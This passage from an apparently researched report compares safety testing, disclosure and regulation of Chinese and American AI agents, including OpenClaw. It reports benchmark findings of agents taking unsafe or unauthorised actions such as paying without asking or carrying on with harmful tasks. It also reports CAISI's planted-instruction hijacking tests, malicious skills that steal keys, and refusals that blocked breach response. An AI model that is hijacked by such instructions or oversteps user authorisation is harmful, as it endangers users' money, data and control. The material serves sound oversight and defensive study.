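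| MAI-UI 8B | Alibaba | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | Alibaba | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | StepFun | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

In the last column, which leaves out useless actions, the two American models come first and second. A random order would produce this result one time in 28. But the researchers didn't choose the models at random; they compared two of the strongest American models with six Chinese ones, at least three of which are small enough to run on modest hardware.

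ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro is a large model, which makes it a fairer comparison with the American models, and its results are close to theirs. It took an unsafe action 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for Gemini. If the two sets of answers are independent samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 is also large but took an unsafe action in almost a quarter of cases, so size doesn't fully explain the differences in safety between models.

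The third column of results matters for AutoGLM, which had the second-lowest rate of unsafe actions but in most cases did nothing useful. This may be partly due to how the researchers connected it to the test. Li and colleagues found that AutoGLM-Phone passed 37.1% of ordinary tasks alone but 68.7% when DeepSeek's model did the planning, and they attributed its earlier failures more to prompts and configuration than to inability. If AutoGLM worked better, it might be safer or more dangerous than these figures suggest.

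The differences were largest on 195 requests that an agent should refuse. The two Alibaba models and the StepFun model acted safely in 0.5% to 5.2% of these cases and carried on with the harmful task in 67% to 70%. This fits CAICT's anonymized finding that many on-device agents don't reliably refuse malicious tasks.

The study has limits as a comparison of countries. All the apps were Chinese, which should have favoured the Chinese models. Tencent's table covers its rivals' models but none of its own. Tang and colleagues also tested models rather than finished products, which may add filters and confirmations. The results also depend on the instructions given to the models. When the team reran some cases and let the models act without asking wherever the request already gave permission, Claude's useless actions rose from 38.0% to 51.5%.

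A smaller test gives a similar ranking. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces 150 harmful phone tasks and 150 ordinary ones. Wizwand's third-party leaderboard, *Mobile Agent Safety and Capability Evaluation on Phone-Harm + Normal-150 (merged)*, lists harm rates on the combined set of 0.2 for GPT-5, 0.42 for Gemini-3, 1.79 for AutoGLM and 2.87 for ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5. The page doesn't explain the units, which are probably percentages, so the order of the models is more informative than the size of the rates.

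*CORA* also points to a kind of disclosure that no developer in this comparison offers, a stated limit on harm. A second model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent acts alone only if the score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, Feng and colleagues use a set of actions that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless:

1. The user or developer picks a harm budget, such as 1%.
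2. For each possible threshold, the program counts the harmful actions that would get through, adds one, and divides by the number of labelled actions plus one.
3. It chooses the highest threshold at which the result stays within the budget. With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, up to nine harmful ones may get through, because (9 + 1) / 1,000 = 1%.

This guarantees an average rate if future actions resemble the labelled ones, but new apps and new attacks could easily make them differ. The 1% limit also covers all proposed actions, including those the agent hands back to the user. If it hands back half, up to 2% of the actions it carries out alone could be harmful. The risk also adds up over a task. At the average of 23 steps per task that Li and colleagues measured for their system, a 1% rate would allow roughly one harmful action in every four or five tasks.

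### Planted instructions and misuse

CAISI has twice tested whether Chinese and American models follow planted instructions. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models.

The result for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 was much better. CAISI placed the agent in a simulated office with synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a separate set of examples, chose the best one for each model and situation, and then measured how often it worked. The chosen attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system then created new attacks against each model, which GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

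GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's code, each lasting up to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI is part of the US government, and its test setup favoured the American models in one respect. It tested them with the extra filters their developers run on their servers, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers without any. This is a realistic test of a downloaded model, but Z.ai's hosted service may perform differently.

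More refusals don't always mean more safety either, because they can also hinder people responding to a breach. Axios reported that the hosting site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help.

### Whether disclosure has made agents safer

Models from the companies that publish the most tend to behave more safely on these tests, but publishing may not be the reason. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can pay for both safety training and long system cards, and a company with good results has more reason to publish them.

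The Chinese results also vary too much for disclosure to be the main explanation. ByteDance's white paper contains no results on harmful actions, yet its Seed model performed almost as well as Gemini in Tencent's test. Z.ai reported nothing on agent security for GLM-5.2, but CAISI could not hijack it with any known attack. Both companies must have done something right that readers could not have learned from their documents.

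Better evidence supports the narrower claim that outside testing can make a product safer. CAISI's researchers found a way to take over ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw a day later. This required the testers to have access and OpenAI to act on what they found. Publishing the result after the fix let customers and rival developers learn from it. They cannot do the same with CAICT's findings, because CAICT did not name the phones.

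## Chinese filing, labelling and agent rules

Chinese developers publish few safety results, but they have to report to the government on the AI services they offer the public. Four sets of binding rules govern what they report and what their users see. Regulators designed these rules for news feeds, deepfakes and chatbots, so they fit agents imperfectly. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy document specifically about agents, the Implementation Opinions, whose legal force some commentators have overstated.

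### Four binding rules

The duty to file depends on whether a service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", meaning it could sway what many people think or do. The phrase comes from 2018 rules on services such as forums, blogs and chat rooms. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, all the later AI regulations require services with these properties to undergo the security assessment in those rules.

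The dates in the table come from Morrison Foerster. The descriptions of most duties under the algorithm and deep synthesis provisions come from *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

| Rules | In force since | What a developer must do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | File the algorithm and assess its security, if it could sway public opinion; avoid unreasonable price discrimination; let users turn off personalised recommendations | A filing number, and an explanation of how the recommendations basically work |
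| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | File the algorithm if it could sway public opinion, even when only supplying the technology to another company; label synthetic content that could mislead people | A filing number and the labels |
| Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and file, if the service could sway public opinion; take responsibility for the content | A registration number, and an entry in the regulator's list |
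| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Put visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content, and explain them in the user agreement | The visible labels and the explanation |

Reed Smith, another law firm, advises that regulators are likely to treat any agent offered to customers or other outsiders as a service to the public, which needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. A narrow reading of the rules might exempt an agent that has little influence on public opinion, such as one that orders lunch, but relying on that reading is risky. In practice, only companies with a presence in China can file. The maximum fine under the AI rules is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), but the authorities can also shut down the service or revoke the company's licence.

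Companies must also report security incidents to the state. Reed Smith puts the deadline at four hours after detection, or less for the most serious incidents. Companies must tell people whose personal data may be affected, but Reed Smith mentions no duty to inform the public.

### From filing to AutoGLM's users

A filing passes through several hands before any of it reaches a user:

1. The company describes its algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and includes a self-assessment.
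2. For a generative AI service, it also submits a security assessment, which the CAC's local office reviews before the national office does.
3. If the regulators accept the filings, they issue numbers and add the algorithm and the service to public lists.
4. The company displays the numbers in its product.

The AI Agent Index lists three registrations for Z.ai's AutoGLM, all under the name of ChatGLM, the company's chatbot. One covers a "generation algorithm" (number 110108105858001230019) and another a "search algorithm" (110108105858004240011). The third is a model registration, Beijing-ChatGLM-20230822. Both algorithm numbers begin with the code for Haidian, the Beijing district where Z.ai is based, and the digits 23 and 24 near the end probably give the year of filing.

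The model registration apparently dates from 22 August 2023. Z.ai released the first AutoGLM 14 months later, and the version in the Index runs on GLM-4.5, a model from 2025. Z.ai may have sent the regulators newer material since, but a user who looks up the numbers can't tell whether any official has examined the agent or only the earlier chatbot.

The labels are easier to check. Z.ai states that AutoGLM complies with the labelling measures, and the Index's annotators noticed an "AI-generated" mark in the bottom right corner of images made with the product. The measures require providers to describe their labels in the user agreement, which is probably why Z.ai published the statement. But labels cover only part of what an agent does, because actions such as tapping "confirm order" in a delivery app produce no file for AutoGLM to label.

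### What the security assessment covers

The assessment of a generative AI service mostly tests what the model writes. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out a method in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services in February 2024. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 follows the same approach. Morrison Foerster classes the 2024 document as non-mandatory, but applicants use it as a guide to what regulators will look for. It sets several thresholds:

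- Assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

The test questions cover 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. No threshold covers whether an agent pauses before paying or whether it obeys an instruction planted on a restaurant's page.

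The public lists name the algorithm or service and the company behind it, with at most a short description. Little of the rest of this material reaches the public, because no rule requires companies or regulators to publish it. Publishing the test questions and the list of blocked keywords would also let people work out how to get around them, and details of the training data are commercially valuable. Z.ai could still publish its pass rates without revealing any of this.

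### The Implementation Opinions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the Implementation Opinions on 8 May 2026 with the industry ministry and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that phone assistants and other agents had spread quickly and brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. Of the 38 numbered points in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 10 are about security and governance, and 19 describe uses the government wants to encourage, from factory scheduling to drafting legal documents.

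Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must not go beyond what the user authorised.

The three agencies don't assign actions to these classes. In a lunch order, the agent could presumably choose which app to search, but would need authorisation to pay. It's harder to say which decisions belong to the user alone, though taking out a loan at the checkout might be one. It's also unclear how specific an authorisation has to be. "Order my usual lunch" could count as permission to pay, or the agent might have to ask again at the checkout. ByteDance's rule requiring secondary confirmation for transactions would satisfy the stricter reading.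 Open-AutoGLM would satisfy it only if the model marked the payment and the program asked a person.

The user's final say is only useful if it comes in time. A user can cancel a meal before the kitchen starts cooking, but the right to overrule the agent is of little use after it has sent an embarrassing message. A strict reading would require the agent to stop before every irreversible step.

Under Point 11, oversight depends on the sector an agent works in. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's own regulators are to decide which uses are permissible, and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. They don't list the sensitive sectors, but healthcare, transport, media and public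 security are likely candidates, since the agencies support mandatory standards for them elsewhere in the document. Ordering food is probably low-risk, but an agent that pays for it from a bank account is also working in finance.

Recalls would work for hosted agents, but not for downloaded copies of Z.ai's phone agent.

The agencies also want to guide platforms and service providers towards fair user agreements and privacy policies that clearly set out each side's rights and responsibilities. The agencies do not define fairness or specify a remedy for unfair terms. Moonshot's current terms, issued six months after the Opinions, still generally cap its liability to free users at zero.

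Several other proposals could eventually give the public more information. The agencies want to explore a registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, interfaces and compliance certificates. They also want outside test results to help users choose between agents, and they want a voluntary credit system to penalise companies that conceal defects. The government has already taken a step towards identifying agents with its first national standard for connecting them, as Cao (2026) reported in June in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*.

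### Whether the Opinions bind anyone

The translated text of the Opinions contains no effective date or penalties, although some commentary describes them as enforceable from 15 July 2026. The agencies mostly say they will "explore", "encourage", "study" or "improve" things, and where they mention filing and recalls, they refer to existing laws, regulations and standards.

The opening lines also suggest that the Opinions are not binding. In the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, the agencies write that they drew up the Opinions to implement the State Council's "AI+" policy on spreading AI through the economy. Chinese regulators normally begin binding measures by citing the laws that authorise them, and the generative AI measures cite the Cybersecurity Law in this way. China's Administrative Penalty Law also bars policy documents of this rank from creating penalties.

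Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the central government's website, calls the Opinions "guidelines". Asked about next steps, the CAC's official said the agencies would improve supporting policies and coordinate their work. Morrison Foerster lists the Opinions under national laws and regulations, but describes them as a "policy framework" and gives no effective date. The Opinions are therefore policy, and a company can't be fined for breaching them alone.

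The July date probably comes from a different regulation, which covers humanlike AI services such as virtual companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The regulation prompted ByteDance and Alibaba to announce that they would close their chat characters. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported this under a headline about the two companies "disabling AI agents", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the agent policy was about to take effect.

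The Opinions still matter to developers because regulators can turn parts of them into binding rules or mandatory standards. Regulators can also already enforce personal data and network security laws against companies that sell agents.

### TC260's agent report and Framework 3.0

TC260 has been working on more technical guidance, and in spring 2026 it published a 90-page report on agent safety that maps 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. AI Safety in China notes that the report deals mainly with near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control.

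The committee proposed eight new standards and prioritised six of them for the next year or two. A general framework for agent security is likely to come first. Another of the six would cover security testing and could fill the gap in the current assessment if regulators made it part of filing.

TC260 also writes practice guides, which Morrison Foerster describes as practical guidance rather than binding regulation. A July 2026 guide on deploying and using agents grew out of concern about the open-source agent OpenClaw. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner used it to prepare a checklist, PCPD (2026), which advises organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use agents to process personal data. A draft guide on security when agents interact was open for comment for two weeks, until 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent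 Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

On 14 September 2026 the government issued version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, in 2024, covered risks in AI technology and its uses. Version 2.0 added wider effects, such as challenges to employment. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it also had more than 30 safety measures, including a way to roll a system back to an earlier version during development and checks on outside tools before deployment. Version 3.0 puts more emphasis on agents and on AI with a physical body, such as robots.

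Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the framework is a voluntary benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee products. Wen also expects it to help companies that adopt its recommendations win users' trust. That would be easier if the companies published evidence that they had adopted them.

### Industry pledges

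Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these commitments with those that 16 companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

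Both groups promised to have testers attack their models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese companies promised more on data security, critical infrastructure and open-source projects. The Seoul commitments centre on setting thresholds for unacceptable risks and deciding what to do when a model reaches them. American labs organise their safety frameworks around such thresholds, so this difference helps explain why Chinese developers have few such frameworks.

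Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed both sets of commitments. A year later, the AI Agent Index still listed no published risk evaluation for its agent AutoGLM. Z.ai may have thought that the commitments covered its models and not individual agents.

Pledges specifically about agents multiplied in 2026. Thirteen companies signed safety commitments through the alliance in February, and Baidu and other internet companies joined a pact on personal data in July, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Twenty organisations led by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, launched a broader convention on 4 November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the participants and lists eight measures, including security defences, user protection and faster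 use of agents in industry. The founding companies accept public oversight, but none of the eight measures is about publishing test results, and the public can oversee little without them.

Voluntary pledges have sometimes led to law in China. Singer points out that recommendations and a joint pledge from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The agent pledges could also lead to law, although nothing in them guarantees it.

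### Newer rules with legal force

The newer binding rules affect agent products only indirectly. The companion regulation covers services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts productivity assistants, so an agent that only orders food should fall outside it. According to a blog at the University of Cologne, a covered service needs a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers eight areas. An app that offers companionship and can also operate a phone might need an assessment for its companion functions.

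On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that also require companies to have internal ethics committees. A committee must review an AI project before it goes ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. Companies can send reviews to outside service centres. AI Safety in China's account of the measures includes no requirement to publish the conclusions.

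Courts may provide another check. In September the Supreme People's Court released its first document on deciding AI disputes, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). Among other subjects, the document covers the use of AI to obtain and disclose personal information, which could matter to a user whose agent posts their home address online.

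China is still discussing a general AI law. AI Safety in China reported that the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, and China Policy notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted comprehensive laws. The newest draft, from Nanjing University, is only 13 pages long and would leave most details to later rules. But two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for a unified law or that a systematic one was inadvisable, because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

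### Whether filing replaces publication

The public record may be thin because Chinese companies report to the state instead of the public. A safety team with limited time has reason to put filings before system cards, since a rejected filing can delay a launch and a missing system card can't. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that the labelling rules drove an increase in enforcement during the year, which gives companies another reason to put compliance first. Z.ai's record fits this explanation. The company has three registrations and a labelling statement for AutoGLM, but the Index found no published safety test of the agent.

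A filing could replace a publication, however, only if it contained similar information. The public record lacks results on how agents act, such as how often they pay without asking, and the security assessment mainly covers what a model writes. Regulators can ask a company for more than the standards require, and Z.ai may have given them unpublished agent tests, but the filing rules alone give no reason to think it did.

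Products outside the filing system don't publish more about safety either. The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover Manus, which a Singapore company sells abroad, or Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, which is open-source code rather than a hosted service. Manus scored as low as any product in the Index, and Mobile-Agent did little better. Manus is weak evidence on its own, since its founders may have brought their documentation habits from China.

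Filing might explain why the Chinese products in the Index disclose somewhat less than Western business software. But that software discloses much less than the big American labs' chat products, and Chinese filing can't explain this larger gap.

Some companies publish safety material in addition to making their required filings with the state. Alibaba has released a report on its alignment measures, attack testing and content-screening tools, according to AI Safety in China, and DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in *Nature*. These documents cover models more than agents.

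Z.ai tells users what Chinese regulators require companies to disclose, such as a registration number or how labels work. But the regulators don't require companies to publish how often an agent makes a harmful mistake. A simpler explanation may therefore be that the lack of a duty to publish matters more than the duty to file.

Small safety teams probably contribute too. This explanation fits Moonshot, whose technicians complained of scarce computing power, better than ByteDance, which reportedly now has a department for AI data and safety. Open-weight release may also reduce the pressure to publish, because outsiders can test the model and other companies build the finished products. AI Safety in China judged in October 2026 that new Chinese export controls would not end such releases. Developers of open-weight models can still publish their own tests, and Z.ai did so for GLM-5.3's capabilities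 but not for its safety.

The Chinese government encourages commercial haste. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and Geopolitechs sums up the government's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argued that China's AI laws offered the public little protection and mainly sent a "strong pro-growth signal" to industry. If Zhang is right, filing takes too little work to use up a company's safety effort. Zhang's argument predates the labelling measures and the companion regulation, so it may understate what companies now have to do. Haste also can't fully explain why Chinese companies publish less than American labs, which are also rushing to release products.

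Filing explains well why Chinese users see numbers and labels, but it is a weak explanation for the missing tests of agents. A better test of the explanation would compare what one company publishes about the same agent in China and in a country that requires public disclosure. If the company published more abroad, that would suggest the difference comes from the law rather than from its staff or computing power.

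## Official warnings about OpenClaw in China

Chinese filing rules require companies to give safety information to the state, and little of it reaches the public. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, however, six national bodies published warnings or instructions for its users in less than two months. Their advice reached a very large audience, but customers could not use it to judge whether Tencent's version was safer than Alibaba's.

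### An agent with no Chinese developer

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which came out in November 2025 and was formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In mid-February 2026, he joined OpenAI and moved the project to an open-source foundation, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

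OpenClaw usually runs on the user's own computer. The user gives it tasks through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and a language model, either on the same computer or in the cloud, selects its actions. The agent can run system commands, open files and control a browser. Users can extend it with add-ons called skills, which they can download from a marketplace called ClawHub.

Chinese users called setting up OpenClaw "raising a lobster", after its logo. People in some places queued to try such agents, according to China Daily's *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026). Qi's *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026) reports that the cities of Hefei and Shenzhen issued policies to support the agents' use. But many people without technical skills soon found that a local agent took too much time, effort and money, according to Global Voices.

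No Chinese company was responsible for OpenClaw as a whole, so regulators could not simply ask its developer to file the product or correct its manual. This is probably one reason the authorities wrote so much about it.

### Seven documents in eight weeks

The industry ministry's vulnerability database, NVDB, issued the first warning on 5 February. VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* says the warning was not a ban. Most of the other documents came in March.

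| Date in 2026 | Issued by | Main advice to users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | NVDB | Check whether outsiders can reach the agent over the internet; add identity checks and access controls |
| 10 March | CNCERT, the national emergency response team | Isolate the agent, keep logs, protect passwords and keys, install plugins only from trusted sources |
| 11 March | NVDB | Follow "six dos and six don'ts", including confirmation of important operations |
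| 13 March | A notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security | Keep the agent off the public internet; let it run only approved commands |
| 17 March | Ministry of State Security | Tighten control over the agent |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Use a separate device or a closed-off environment; keep sensitive personal data out |
| 31 March | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee (draft) | Take security measures at every stage from installation to removal |

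CNCERT warned of four dangers, according to CGTN (2026). Hidden instructions on a web page could cause OpenClaw to leak system keys. The agent could also misinterpret a request and delete emails or production data. Malicious skills could steal keys or make the computer part of a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. Finally, attackers could exploit flaws that were already public.

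The Ministry of State Security warned of many of the same risks, including device takeover, data theft and excessive permissions, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). The ministry called its document the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" and added a warning about misinformation. According to AI Safety in China, the manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times.

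Government bodies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, were stricter with their own staff. They told employees in internal notices not to deploy OpenClaw on work computers, although some required only prior approval, according to unnamed people cited in The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026).

### How practical the advice was

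NVDB's second document, which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) dates to 11 March, has the clearest rule on confirmation. In the full text, reprinted by the news site Huanqiu, NVDB tells users to require a second confirmation or human approval before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. "Sending data" arguably covers a message to a courier, which ByteDance's six categories for its Doubao assistant don't clearly cover.

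NVDB also adapts its advice to four uses:

- **Office work.** Companies should run the agent on a separate part of their network and test it first.
- **Programming and maintenance.** Users should prefer a virtual machine or sandbox, and block dangerous commands.
- **Personal assistance.** The agent should open only the folders it needs, and users should either forbid high-risk commands or confirm them twice.
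- **Financial trading.** A person should review key operations, and an emergency cut-off should stop an agent that keeps placing orders.

NVDB's advice on skills is harder to follow because it tells users to check a skill's code before installing it, which most people who can't program are unable to do. It also tells users to avoid any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password.

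Reading a skill's code before using it would also miss some attacks. The notification centre reported on an analysis of 3,016 ClawHub skills, which found malicious code in 336. (The centre gives this as 10.8%, but the counts work out at 11.1%.) According to the copy on Huanqiu, the analysis also found that 2.9% of the skills, or about 87, fetched content from an outside server while running, in order to execute it. Reading the code of these skills beforehand offers little protection, because an attacker can later change what the server sends. The centre's advice to let the agent run only approved commands would help more.

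CNCERT urged users to disable automatic updates, while NVDB told them to turn on automatic update reminders. CNCERT's advice appears among its recommendations on plugins, so it probably meant that skills shouldn't change without the user's knowledge. Both bodies wanted users to install security patches promptly, but a user who saw only a short summary might misread CNCERT's advice and turn off updates to OpenClaw itself.

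The 22 March guidelines would restrict the agent most. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that CNCERT and the association advised individuals not to install OpenClaw on an everyday work computer, run it with administrator privileges, or store or process sensitive personal data in it. A user who followed this advice closely would be much safer but would have to give up many of the tasks that made OpenClaw attractive, such as ordering lunch, which requires an address, and sorting email, which requires access to the inbox.

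Better default settings could have made some of this advice unnecessary. The notification centre found that OpenClaw accepted connections from any outside address by default, required no login for remote access and stored keys and chats unencrypted. It said 85% of installations were exposed to the public internet. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's undated *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* attributes the open connection setting to older versions. If that is right, OpenClaw's programmers protected new users who had never read a warning by changing the setting, but people running old copies still had to act.

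The university also warned that strangers who charge to install OpenClaw could plant malicious software or steal keys. Complicated security advice may increase demand for these services.

### From a draft on OpenClaw to a guide for all agents

TC260's draft was more systematic than the earlier alerts. According to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026), it covered cloud security, suppliers and "shadow agents", which employees install without approval. It also helped users choose a cloud environment. The draft addressed people and organisations that deploy open-source agents, and excluded commercialised systems. That exclusion could matter a good deal for companies that turned OpenClaw into a product.

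The final version came out on 1 July and covers agents generally. TC260 wants organisations to assess an agent before use, strengthen its security before deployment, restrict its permissions throughout and erase its data when they retire it, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). Like TC260's other practice guides, the final version isn't binding in itself.

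### Chinese hosted and derived versions

A company that hosts OpenClaw can set up isolation and access controls for its customers. By April, leading Chinese AI and cloud companies commonly offered ready-made installations or managed hosting, according to a guide from the AI Industry Alliance, AIIA (2026). Customers in finance, manufacturing and government were trying out such agents on private networks with minimal permissions. Tencent launched Clawbot inside WeChat in March.

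Alibaba Cloud sells protection that customers can add to OpenClaw. Its *OpenClaw Runtime Protection Plugin Installation Guide* describes a plugin that connects the agent to the company's filtering service, which looks for prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, malicious files and content that breaks the rules. The customer has to install the plugin, authorise it and review the default detection policy, so a company can run OpenClaw on Alibaba's cloud without this filter. The description of what the filter looks for also doesn't show how much it catches.

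Huawei's Kunpeng business lists OpenClaw commands that need a person's approval. A customer can check whether an installation stops for approval at each one, which would be much harder with a general instruction to confirm "important operations".

By 11 March, the security company Qihoo 360 had published a guide to deploying OpenClaw that warned about leaked credentials, according to gmt8press (2026). It then shipped its own OpenClaw-based assistant, 360 Security Claw, with a private encryption key in the installation package. Attackers could have used the key to intercept and alter users' communications, according to an AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). Following all of NVDB's advice on permissions and skills would not have protected customers from this flaw.

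Companies also helped to write the shared advice. NVDB drew up its dos and don'ts with agent providers and security firms, and Tencent Cloud was a main author of the alliance's guide. This gave officials access to practical experience and may explain why much of the advice is so similar. Some of what Tencent knows about the risks therefore appears in a general guide to OpenClaw-type agents, which doesn't commit Tencent to any particular setting in Clawbot.

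### OpenClaw's own advisories and Western guidance

OpenClaw's developers publish security advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and NVDB tells Chinese users to follow the project's announcements. CERT-Bund, a German government computer emergency team, listed 67 flaws in the software, most rated "high" and some "critical". According to heise online's *Over 60 security vulnerabilities in AI assistant OpenClaw resolved*, the project's own advisories gave severity ratings but no CVE numbers, the standard identifiers security teams use to match a flaw with the software they run. Without these numbers, teams can more easily miss a patch.

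European authorities gave much of the same advice as Chinese authorities but were more willing to tell ordinary people not to use OpenClaw. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended it only for IT professionals who know how to secure a server, and advised them to run it on a dedicated system or in a sandbox, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*. The BSI had also found malware in many skills.

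The Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw on 12 February, a week after NVDB's first alert. In April a Dutch state secretary told parliament that people should be very restrained in using such experimental agents and keep them off systems holding private or confidential data (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*). Britain's data protection commissioner, by contrast, called agentic AI a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*.

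On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), together with the National Security Agency and partners from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, published the main American guidance on adopting agentic AI services. It covered agentic AI in general, whereas Chinese bodies had by then spent three months on the risks of one program, OpenClaw.

Among Western companies, Nvidia offers NemoClaw, a version based on OpenClaw with settings that customers can inspect. Nvidia's *配置 NemoClaw Agent 示例应用* includes an example that sets up an agent to prepare a daily news summary and lists three websites it may contact. If a planted instruction told the agent to send a password to an attacker's server, the list should block the connection. Planted instructions could still reach the agent, because one of the three sites is Hacker News, where strangers can post text. The page gives instructions rather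 than test results, so it resembles Kunpeng's list more than an American system card.

### Reach without product tests

Government warnings have advantages for software like OpenClaw. A small open-source project can't easily reach a million Chinese readers, and a cloud company that earns money from hosting OpenClaw has little reason to publicise how many skills are malicious. The notification centre published that number and a breakdown of 82 recent flaws by severity. The project's openness also helped. According to AI Safety in China, researchers from CAICT and two Chinese universities disclosed a flaw and supplied a patch.

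Views and forwards of the warnings don't show that anyone changed a setting. The centre found that 85% of installations were exposed to the internet. Repeating the count with the same method would show whether that share had changed, but a fall could be due to better defaults in new versions rather than the warnings.

For hosted versions, the missing evidence has to come from the companies or from someone who tests their products. In its March guidelines, CNCERT already calls on cloud providers to assess their security, and the alliance has tested cloud platforms. If the providers and the alliance published their results by product, customers could compare how often Tencent's and Alibaba's versions stop before deleting a file, or how many planted instructions get through. Customers can't make these comparisons from the official advice, because it is the same for every host.

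## What US and European law makes developers publish

American and European laws now require large developers to publish some safety documents that used to be voluntary. Almost all of these documents describe the model beneath the agent. Unless a law requires a company to publish how often its hosted agent stops before deleting a file, customers depend on the company to do so voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, still does not have to publish how often its Dots pay for something without asking.

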